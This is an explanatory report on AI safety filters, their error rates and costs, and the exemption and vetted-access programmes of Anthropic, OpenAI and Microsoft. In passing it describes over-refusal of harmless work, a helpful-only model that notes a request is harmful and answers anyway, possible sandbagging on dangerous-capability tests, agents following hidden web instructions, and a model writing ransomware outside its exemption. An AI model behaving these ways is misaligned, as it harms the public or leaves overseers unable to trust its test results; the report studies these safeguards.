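To estimate those rates, researchers test guards on texts already labelled harmful or harmless. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. It also used 5,000 combinations of a prompt, a model's written reasoning and its reply. Four models wrote the replies. The researchers included two altered versions that no longer refused, so that the test would contain enough harmful text.

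General-purpose models can serve as guards too. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check a system that plans research, looks up sources and writes a report. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compared a specially trained guard with a general model with no extra training, on 607 texts from the subject area the guard was built for.

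| Guard | What it checked | Harmless text blocked | Harmful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts in English and Chinese | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Replies to such prompts | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | The reasoning behind those replies | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | Requests to a research system | 8% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests to a research system | 8% | 36% |
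| GPT-4o | The system's research plans | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The system's research plans | 58% | 15% |
| General model, no extra training | COGNIT-Guard's test texts | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| COGNIT-Guard | COGNIT-Guard's test texts | 0.4% | 1.6% |

PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance of errors among the 18 guards. Most of the others made mostly one kind of error. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma blocked a lot of harmless text, while Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard erred mostly by letting harmful text through. Even a guard that tends towards one kind of error also makes the other. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general description of investment products as unqualified financial advice, but passed crude sexual material because the text was framed as comedy.

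ShieldGemma's result is the reverse of its result on the *Safety-Flag* benchmark, where it missed half the harmful items. A guard's error rate depends partly on the test, so a deployer can't assume the same rate will hold for a different product. The error rate also depends on how the texts were labelled. Three language models labelled the texts for Wu and colleagues by majority vote, and people checked the results. One of the three was a Qwen model, and the two best guards are modified Qwen models, so they may share some of its labelling tendencies.

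COGNIT-Guard's low error rates come from the easiest kind of test, in which the texts resemble the guard's training material. The sample was also small. The guard wrongly blocked one of 238 harmless texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%. The comparison with the untrained model is more informative, because both were tested on the same texts and the difference was very large.

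A guard can have a low false-positive rate because its rules are permissive. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other guards, GradSafe and JBShield, rejected three and one, and it attributes the lower numbers to more permissive rules rather than better judgement. Research systems show the same trade-off. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the guard raised the share of unsafe material stopped from 53.6% to 62.5%, but wrong refusals also rose, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

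False-positive rates are usually lower in ordinary use than on test sets, because researchers fill those sets with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Most versions of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) blocked 13.6% to 15.4% of the requests in two such sets. On real harmless text traffic, the guard's versions blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of requests on average. Even at the lower rate, a guard would wrongly block about 37,000 of every million harmless requests. Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of live traffic, but they screen for a much narrower range of harm.

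### What a wrong block costs

A wrong block can stop a useful task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on AI agents that control robots. Without a guard, an agent completed 61.9% of its safe tasks. When a guard called EMBGuard checked its plans, the agent completed 45.2%, because the guard raised false alarms on 26.8% of harmless instructions. Llama Guard, used before the agent had made a plan, raised far fewer false alarms, and the agent completed 59.2% of its safe tasks.

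A provider may still be right to accept many wrong blocks. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $L$ the loss if the model answers a harmful request, and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when $pL > (1-p)c$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If answering a harmful request about pathogens is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly everything it blocks may then be harmless, even if the filter estimates every probability correctly. Falling back to a weaker model justifies an even wider filter, because the user still gets an answer and a wrong block does less harm.

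This calculation is only as good as the estimate of $c$, and Amer and colleagues argue that people tend to assume, without checking, that blocking is the safe error. A filter might withhold a warning, an idea for a treatment, an unfamiliar way to find a security flaw, or even criticism that would have exposed a fault in the filter's own rules. Amer and colleagues don't claim to have found a filter that did any of this, but the student teams that Campbell and colleagues studied did lose legitimate help with defending computer systems.

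The harm from a refusal is also hard to measure, because even when a user reports it, nobody can easily work out how much the missing answer would have helped.

### The Claude Fable 5 filters

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose to accept that its filters would block many harmless requests. The filters covered computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice when this happened. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the filters would catch harmless requests, and later explained that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

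According to Anthropic, the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for a particular group of users could be much higher. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the filters diverted all of those and no others, the average would be 4%, but biologists could not use Fable 5 for their work.

In many of these cases, the classifier was correctly applying Anthropic's rule. Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", so the classifier was supposed to block even harmless questions about cells. A perfect classifier would still have turned away most biologists until Anthropic changed the rule.

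The loudest objections were to the hidden safeguard, which weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models instead of passing those requests to another model. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company added the limit because it worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

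Critics objected to both the secrecy and the limit. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Secrecy also made the safeguard's mistakes almost impossible to detect. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the filter had wrongly flagged the request or the model had answered badly, so they had no clear error to report.

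Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden weakening with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the filters. The trade-off is real, but users could not check the promise of few false positives while the safeguard was hidden.

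At the end of June, Anthropic made the computer-security filter stricter after outside researchers found a gap. It trained a new classifier that blocked the behaviour they reported in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic announced its narrower biology filter on August 7, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the new filter did little for professional researchers.

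Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% figure in September, and reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer computer security interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Missed requests and the 85% figure

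The 85% figure counts fallbacks, whether the request behind them was harmful or not. It therefore can't show how many harmful requests the new filter misses. Suppose the old filter diverted 10,000 biology requests, of which 20 were harmful, and missed none. Two very different new filters would both cut fallbacks by 85%:

| | Old filter | New filter that misses none | New filter that misses half |
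|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests diverted | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless requests diverted | 9,980 | 1,480 | 1,490 |
| Total fallbacks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful requests missed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Harmful requests are so rare that missing them hardly changes the total. A filter that missed all 20 could produce the same 85%.

Anthropic checked for this and verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But it published no miss rate, and "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9% of the time. It also didn't describe the harmful requests it tested, including how many there were and whether any looked like ordinary research, a disguise that Anthropic itself warns capable attackers use for dangerous work.

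The changes may have both good and bad effects on the miss rate. According to Anthropic, the new classifier better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would reduce false positives without adding misses. But the company also moved the boundary so that more requests pass, and shrank the margin of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. That margin exists partly to catch harmful requests that the classifier mistakes for nearly harmless ones.

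Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by running both classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing how many each one missed. The test would have to be large. If a filter catches all $n$ requests in a random sample, the highest miss rate $q$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a guardrail catches all 300 harmful requests in a test, the result shows only that its miss rate is probably below 1%. Anthropic would need a test of about 3,000 requests with no misses to lower that limit to 0.1%. Either result would apply only to requests like those tested.

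OpenAI published the share of high-risk material that its GPT-5.6 biology safeguards caught, but not their false-positive rate. Anthropic published neither figure for its biology filter. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company's filter is better, or whether Anthropic's August revision made its filter more accurate or mainly more permissive.

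## What counts as an authorised exemption

A provider grants an authorised exemption when it deliberately lifts, for some people, a control that ordinary users can't remove themselves. The control is usually a guardrail, but it can also be the model's safety training, the provider's logging, or a rule in the usage policy. Providers grant exemptions because a filter often can't distinguish a virologist's question from an attacker's.

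A description of an exemption has to say which control the provider lifts, for whom and for what purpose, and which controls remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two exemptions that differ widely on these points. One is for a major life sciences company that Anthropic doesn't name, and the other is for Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US government users with security clearances. Both lift the real-time filter against help with chemical and biological weapons.

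| | Life sciences company | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Control lifted | The filter | The filter and some of the model's own refusals |
| For whom | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anyone with the right clearance and network access |
| Purpose | Legitimate business needs | Classified government work, often on national security |
| What remains | The model's training, monitoring of use, security requirements | Government vetting, isolated and accredited networks |

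A few hundred other users had exemptions in February. Anthropic monitors how its trusted customers use their exemptions, but says it does not currently monitor the use of Claude Gov. It will serve Claude Gov to as many authorised users as it has capacity for, and says that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. Anthropic therefore does not monitor the largest group of potential exempt users. The government may well monitor its own networks, but Anthropic's report contains no evidence of how closely.

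Anthropic has narrowed who can be exempt. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a manual check of an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security. Until November 2025, a large organisation that passed could get an exemption for all its staff. Anthropic still reviews the organisation's security, but it now exempts only employees who demonstrably need an exemption. If 300 of a company's 50,000 staff worked on viruses, this change would cut the number of exempt people to 300.

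### Five kinds of exemption

In the simplest exemption, the provider switches off a filter for an account. The life sciences company has this kind, as do some members of the verification programmes that Anthropic runs for security and biology professionals. The model stays the same, so it can still refuse a request. Providers also switch off some filters that don't screen conversations. For example, when customers fine-tune a Claude model, Anthropic normally screens their training data for harmful material and tests whether the new model has kept its safety training. It turns these checks off in a very small number of especially low-risk cases.

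A permissive model is a version that the provider has trained to refuse fewer requests in a particular field. The main Claude Gov model in February was a lightly fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, including some that Anthropic had not meant to unlock. A provider can turn off a biology filter without affecting the filter for computer security, but training a model to refuse less in one field can make it refuse less in others. Anthropic was looking for deception and sabotage, and found little or no change in either. It tested only the version built on Sonnet 4.5 and lists the alignment of the other Claude Gov models as unknown.

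Developers of a helpful-only model go further and try to remove refusals in every field. Anthropic makes one for each production model, mainly to measure what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get out of the production model. When Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6, it found only rare refusals, which concerned suicide methods and the handling of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In many cases the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway.

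The model also rarely followed system prompt instructions to refuse, so anyone who wants to keep some limits on a helpful-only model can't rely on instructions and needs a filter outside the model. The model would also make a poor judge for such a filter, since it was much more lenient than usual when it graded other models' cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't generally use it for grading. Anthropic is more concerned that the model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which would make those tests useless. It found no clear sign of this but acknowledges that testing for it directly is hard in many fields.

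An exemption from logging or review does not change the filters or the model. Microsoft has separate application forms for modifying guardrails and modifying abuse monitoring. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. If Microsoft approves a request to modify monitoring, its employees no longer review the prompts and replies that its systems flag. A hospital could therefore keep every filter on and still prevent Microsoft's staff from reading its patients' details. A security company might instead want the filters off and monitoring on.

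The last kind is a contract that relaxes the usage policy. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic may permit for carefully selected government bodies. It considers the agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight it has, and whether it is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. The bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking stay in place. In December 2025, these exceptions applied only to models that Anthropic considered safe enough for its lower tier of protections.

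A contract can permit a use without changing the software, so an analyst with written permission may still run into a filter or a refusal. Conversely, a customer without filters may still have contractual limits. The life sciences company may ask about dangerous pathogens, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still forbids it to make a weapon. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that Anthropic was willing to offer Claude Gov without filters but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use and excluded Anthropic from military contracts. A federal judge called this retaliation, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the exclusion in September.

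Anthropic's bug bounty is an unusual exemption of this kind because it lets approved hackers attack the filter but doesn't switch it off for them. The usage policy bans attempts to bypass guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and hackers approved for the programme have that authorisation. Anthropic gives them special access, which they may use only to seek answers to eight harmful questions about biology, and it monitors their attempts. It pays up to $45,000 for a new method that works on all such questions.

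### Permission and settings

To exempt someone from a filter, a provider has to both approve the use and change a setting in its software. If the provider approves a use but doesn't change the setting, perhaps because nobody has updated a new employee's account, the filter still blocks that use. The setting may also let through uses that nobody has approved.

A configuration mistake falls into that last group. The Next Web reported that a flag meant only for internal use at Anthropic turned off the biology filters for outside contractors. The contractors had no exemption, because nobody had decided to give them one. Similarly, if Anthropic's output filters failed and the model kept answering, every user would be unfiltered without being exempt. Anthropic considers such an outage worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is publicly available, though it expects these outages to be rare.

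A thief who steals an exempt customer's access key is also in $S \setminus P$, because the software applies the exemption to whoever uses the key. Anthropic calls this kind of misuse "unlikely, though not implausible". It pays outside companies to search criminal markets for leaked keys, especially those from organisations with exemptions.

A jailbreak belongs to neither set, because the control is on and nobody has approved the use. Under Anthropic's policy, deliberately trying to get round a guardrail is a violation, but a user who runs into a block has not necessarily done anything wrong.

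Customisation needs no individual permission, because the provider has opened the setting to everyone. Providers open different settings, so the same change can be customisation on one service and an exemption on another. For example, any developer can turn off the adjustable filters in Google's Gemini API, but turning off Foundry's four main harm filters requires Microsoft's approval. An exemption is therefore not always riskier than customisation. The two differ in who made the decision and whether anyone checked the customer first.

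### Hard cases

If the pharmacy with the medicines chatbot sets Foundry's self-harm filter for questions to its most lenient level, that is not an exemption, because Microsoft lets every customer do so.

If Microsoft withdrew the lenient level from ordinary customers but let the pharmacy keep it, the pharmacy would become a privileged user even though its settings had not changed.

An exemption can also cover less than the account's settings allow. Suppose a provider approves a tester to look for weaknesses in one bank's website and turns off the computer-security filter for the tester's whole account. Only the work on the bank's site is exempt. If the tester then examines a different company's site, the software won't block the work, but the tester has exceeded the permission. This is not a jailbreak, because the tester hasn't tricked a filter. If the second company never agreed to the test,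 the tester has also broken Anthropic's rule against looking for flaws without the owner's authorisation.

A provider can shrink this gap by tying the exemption to a project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced security filters. Every prompt should name the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network that are off limits. A monitor given these limits should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the test if the model goes outside them. This works well against a model that breaks the limits, but much less well against a dishonest tester, who writes the limits and could add the second company to the list of targets.

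AI agents make it harder to say who is using an exemption. Suppose a biologist has an exemption for a vaccine project and runs an agent under the same account. The software checks only the account, so it lifts the filter for all the agent's requests. If the permission allows the use of agents, the exemption covers the agent's searches for research on the vaccine, but not an unrelated task from a colleague. The agent has no exemption of its own, because the provider vetted the biologist for a particular purpose.

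The agent might also follow instructions hidden in a web page. Neither the provider nor the biologist approved the resulting requests, so they are not exempt, but the biologist may still have to answer for them. Anthropic holds users responsible for making sure their agents follow its policy, including when the agents act through browsers and other tools. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intended. Such a run would be a configuration mistake, even if the employee had an exemption for other work.

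Someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without a filter does not have an authorised exemption, because no provider has lifted a control for them. The same is true if they retrain the model to stop refusing. The retrained model may be as unrestricted as a company's helpful-only model, but no provider has approved the user or the purpose, and no provider has any remaining control to enforce.

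The same model can still involve an exemption if a company offers it online behind a filter and turns the filter off for one customer. If a developer publishes a model under a licence that bans military use and then waives the ban for one army, that army also has an exemption, even if it runs the model on its own computers and there was never a filter to remove.

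## Exemptions for vetted customers

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that loosens the limits on computer-security work for customers they have checked. Both programmes respond to a complaint from defenders, many of whom found that leading models refused a high share of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Microsoft has a broader approval process for customers who want to turn its content filters partly or fully off.

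### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work. Willison (2026) says the check uses a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI barred everyone in the pilot from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

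In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers and a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive model for security work that could look for malware and flaws in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, but not to US government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

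OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels differed in May. A user asks for working code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declines when the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for the live attack and tests it on a local server. Nothing in the request shows that the user has permission to test that website, so the different treatment depends entirely on what OpenAI knows about the account.

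In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters on security requests to its general models, and Daybreak Red added models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
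|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training led it to refuse nearly all of these requests. Blue helps with milder work, such as malware analysis, that the filters may block but the model will do. Customers need a different model for the most aggressive work.

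By the end of November 2026, the benefits also depended on which model the customer chose. OpenAI lists them by tier:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
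| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a separate approval |

A Blue customer therefore gets no extra freedom on OpenAI's newest general models. After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to switch it on before making a request. This reduces the chance that an approved person uses the looser settings by accident.

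OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers on November 5. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the release came with extra identity and account checks, and that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. OpenAI warns that these steps don't guarantee approval, and neither does buying a contract. Approved customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for others. Some safeguards can block a request even in Red.

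### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had one level of access, for its Opus and Sonnet models. A September approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), told a customer that basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug hunting would "no longer be blocked by default". The approval covered one account, and the customer had to apply separately for each of its others.

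Anthropic handled its Mythos models separately. Claude Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with filters strong enough for general release. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos itself through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The group included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

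The October revision brought Mythos into the programme and divided access into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
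| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Filters for other fields stay on, so a security company with Specialized Access is still subject to Anthropic's biology safeguards. A virologist needs a separate exemption, like those Anthropic has granted to life sciences organisations.

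Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must describe itself, document the company's security programme and confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance. It must also supply professional certificates, published work or an edited test report. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

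Applicants also have to attest to their own security. Defense Access customers must use a second login step besides the password and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys and require a login method that a fake website can't capture. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds a single company login and malware protection on managed devices.

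Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic doesn't name the agency or say whether the government can veto an applicant. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

Customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it when they use the programme internally. Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

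An approved security company needs a further approval for each service before it can use its access for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the company's own staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. These limits matter because Anthropic has checked the company but not its customers.

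In October, Anthropic also gave its reasons for refusing applicants. An organisation may be refused because its main business is not defence, because Anthropic can't confirm who it is, or because it operates where a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since they may pass on what they learn or use it for other purposes. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

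### Microsoft's approval process

Microsoft lets customers apply for an exemption only if they have an account team or are in an eligible programme. An account team may know a good deal about a customer's business, but having one is poor evidence of good intentions, because it mostly shows that the customer is large or valuable enough for Microsoft to assign it staff.

In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) described a startup that handles sensitive material. The company had already relaxed its filters as far as it could, but they still blocked a prompt in which staff found nothing dangerous. It applied for modified guardrails and was rejected, with "Unmanaged" as the only reason. Microsoft also said it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer, so the startup could not qualify, whatever evidence it could offer about its work.

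This is one company's account, and outsiders can't easily confirm a false positive. But the reason for the refusal is consistent with Microsoft's published rule.

### The argument for checking identity

OpenAI's argument starts from the dual-use problem, which is that the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Facts about the person making the request can supply some of the missing evidence, so a provider can give more help to people it has verified, with less risk than giving that help to everyone. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

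Suppose a share $b$ of the people who request some kind of exploit are attackers. If a check approves a share $a$ of honest applicants and a share $m$ of attackers, then the share of approved users who are attackers is

$$b' = \frac{mb}{mb + a(1-b)}.$$

The check helps whenever $m$ is smaller than $a$. If 10,000 people want the exploit and 100 of them are attackers, a strict check that approves 60% of the honest people and 2% of the attackers lets through 5,940 honest users and 2 attackers. The attackers' share falls from 1% to 0.034%.

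That may be enough to change the right decision. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, a provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The provider should refuse everyone if it can't tell users apart, but should help those who pass the check.

The argument could fail if attackers pass the check more often than the provider expects, or if they steal accounts from people who passed honestly. The 3,960 honest people whom the strict check rejects also get no exemption.

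### Evidence of identity and evidence of intent

A passport shows a person's name, which is weak evidence of why they want an exploit. A certificate or a client's reference is better evidence because it shows that the person does security testing for a living, so Anthropic has a good reason to ask for more than an ID at its higher tiers. Even a certified tester can turn to crime or test a system without permission.

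Identity checks can discourage misuse even when they reveal little about a customer's intent. A person who has submitted a passport knows that the provider can connect an attack to their name. The deterrent depends on monitoring, because someone must notice an attack before anyone can trace it. It is also weaker for people the police cannot reach.

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a security practitioner, compares the checks to the "know your customer" rules for banks. Banks must verify who owns an account, learn what normal activity looks like for that customer, and watch high-risk customers more closely. Anthropic's programme has versions of all these steps. US law makes banks liable for some of what their customers do, which gives them a strong reason to carry out the steps well. Helton suspects that AI companies may be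 preparing for similar liability, but no court has yet decided whether it applies to them.

In April, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused a harmless request to look for patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Anthropic approved Helton's own application for dual-use work within a few days, after a check that Helton thought was "not exactly robust". The approval did not cover ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 still wrote some when Helton asked.

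The ransomware test is better evidence about the remaining limits than about the identity check, since Anthropic was apparently right to regard Helton as a genuine professional. If an exemption for penetration testing also lets ransomware through, a single mistaken approval does much more damage than Anthropic planned for. Helton tested one model, six months before Anthropic divided the programme into tiers. In theory, the new tiers reduce the danger, because a malware analyst no longer gets the same access as a team that writes attack tools.

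### Stolen accounts

In the example above, the strict check left 2 attackers among 5,942 approved users. If thieves take over just 1 in 1,000 of the honest users' accounts, they add about 6 more:

| | No check | Strict check | Strict check and stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 9,900 | 5,940 | 5,934 |
| Attackers | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Attackers' share | 1% | 0.034% | 0.13% |

The attackers' share is back above the 0.1% limit, so the provider should no longer offer the exemption. Better account protection would then help more than stricter checks on applicants, because most of the attackers never applied. Exempt accounts could also be stolen more often than ordinary ones, because they are worth more to criminals.

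The security rules in both programmes address this risk. A physical key protects against fake login pages because it responds only to the genuine site. A stolen access key that expires after seven days can be used for at most a week. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

The account security that OpenAI requires can also lock out the rightful owner. When individuals set it up, it disables passwords, codes sent by text message and the usual email recovery. OpenAI warns that people who lose their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

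Account security does not stop an AI agent from going beyond its instructions while an honest customer is using it. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. It recommends isolating these models from sensitive systems and defining which targets they may interact with.

### Honest people who can't prove their role

The checks favour applicants with a documented track record. A new testing firm may be competent but lack a year of registration, an accreditation and past clients. Independent testers have a harder problem, because Anthropic gives individuals only Defense Access, which doesn't include general penetration testing. They can look for bugs within that tier's limits, but for work outside those limits they have to join or found an organisation.

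Location can also count against an applicant. A hospital's security team could satisfy every other requirement and still be refused because its government might seize the access, a problem the team can't fix by sending better evidence. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but the people it excludes may have to use weaker tools against the same attackers everyone else faces.

Both companies have tried to soften these effects. OpenAI argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants to replace manual decisions with automated checks against objective criteria. Anthropic gives applicants for its higher tiers access to any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. Customers without an exemption can also use its ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws.

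In August, Anthropic described a way to help defenders without having to trust them as much. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because an attacker can steer it. The company's security scanner therefore runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, so the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit.

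This probably reduces the risk a good deal, but the dual-use problem remains because someone who scans stolen code would still receive a list of its weak points. The scanner is also open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, so it doesn't yet help independent testers.

### The cost in privacy

Applicants give up privacy when they hand over identity documents, and again afterwards if the provider keeps and examines their work. That work can be unusually sensitive. For example, a penetration tester's conversations may describe exactly how to break into a client's network, and a copy on the provider's servers gives thieves another place to steal this information from.

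The provider has good reason to want the data, because once it has lifted a filter, monitoring is its main way to notice that an approved user has become an attacker or that a thief has taken over the account. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models for customers who don't let it see how they use them. By default, Anthropic has people review what its automated checks flag. It restricts the programme on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock doesn't yet support this review.

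Customers also worry that a provider will use the data for purposes other than safety. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards against misuse. According to Johnson, this applied even to people who had set their accounts not to share data. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their methods and then compete with their businesses.

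Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that customers could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. That answers the main complaint if OpenAI keeps to it, but customers can't see how OpenAI uses their data internally, so they have to trust that it does.

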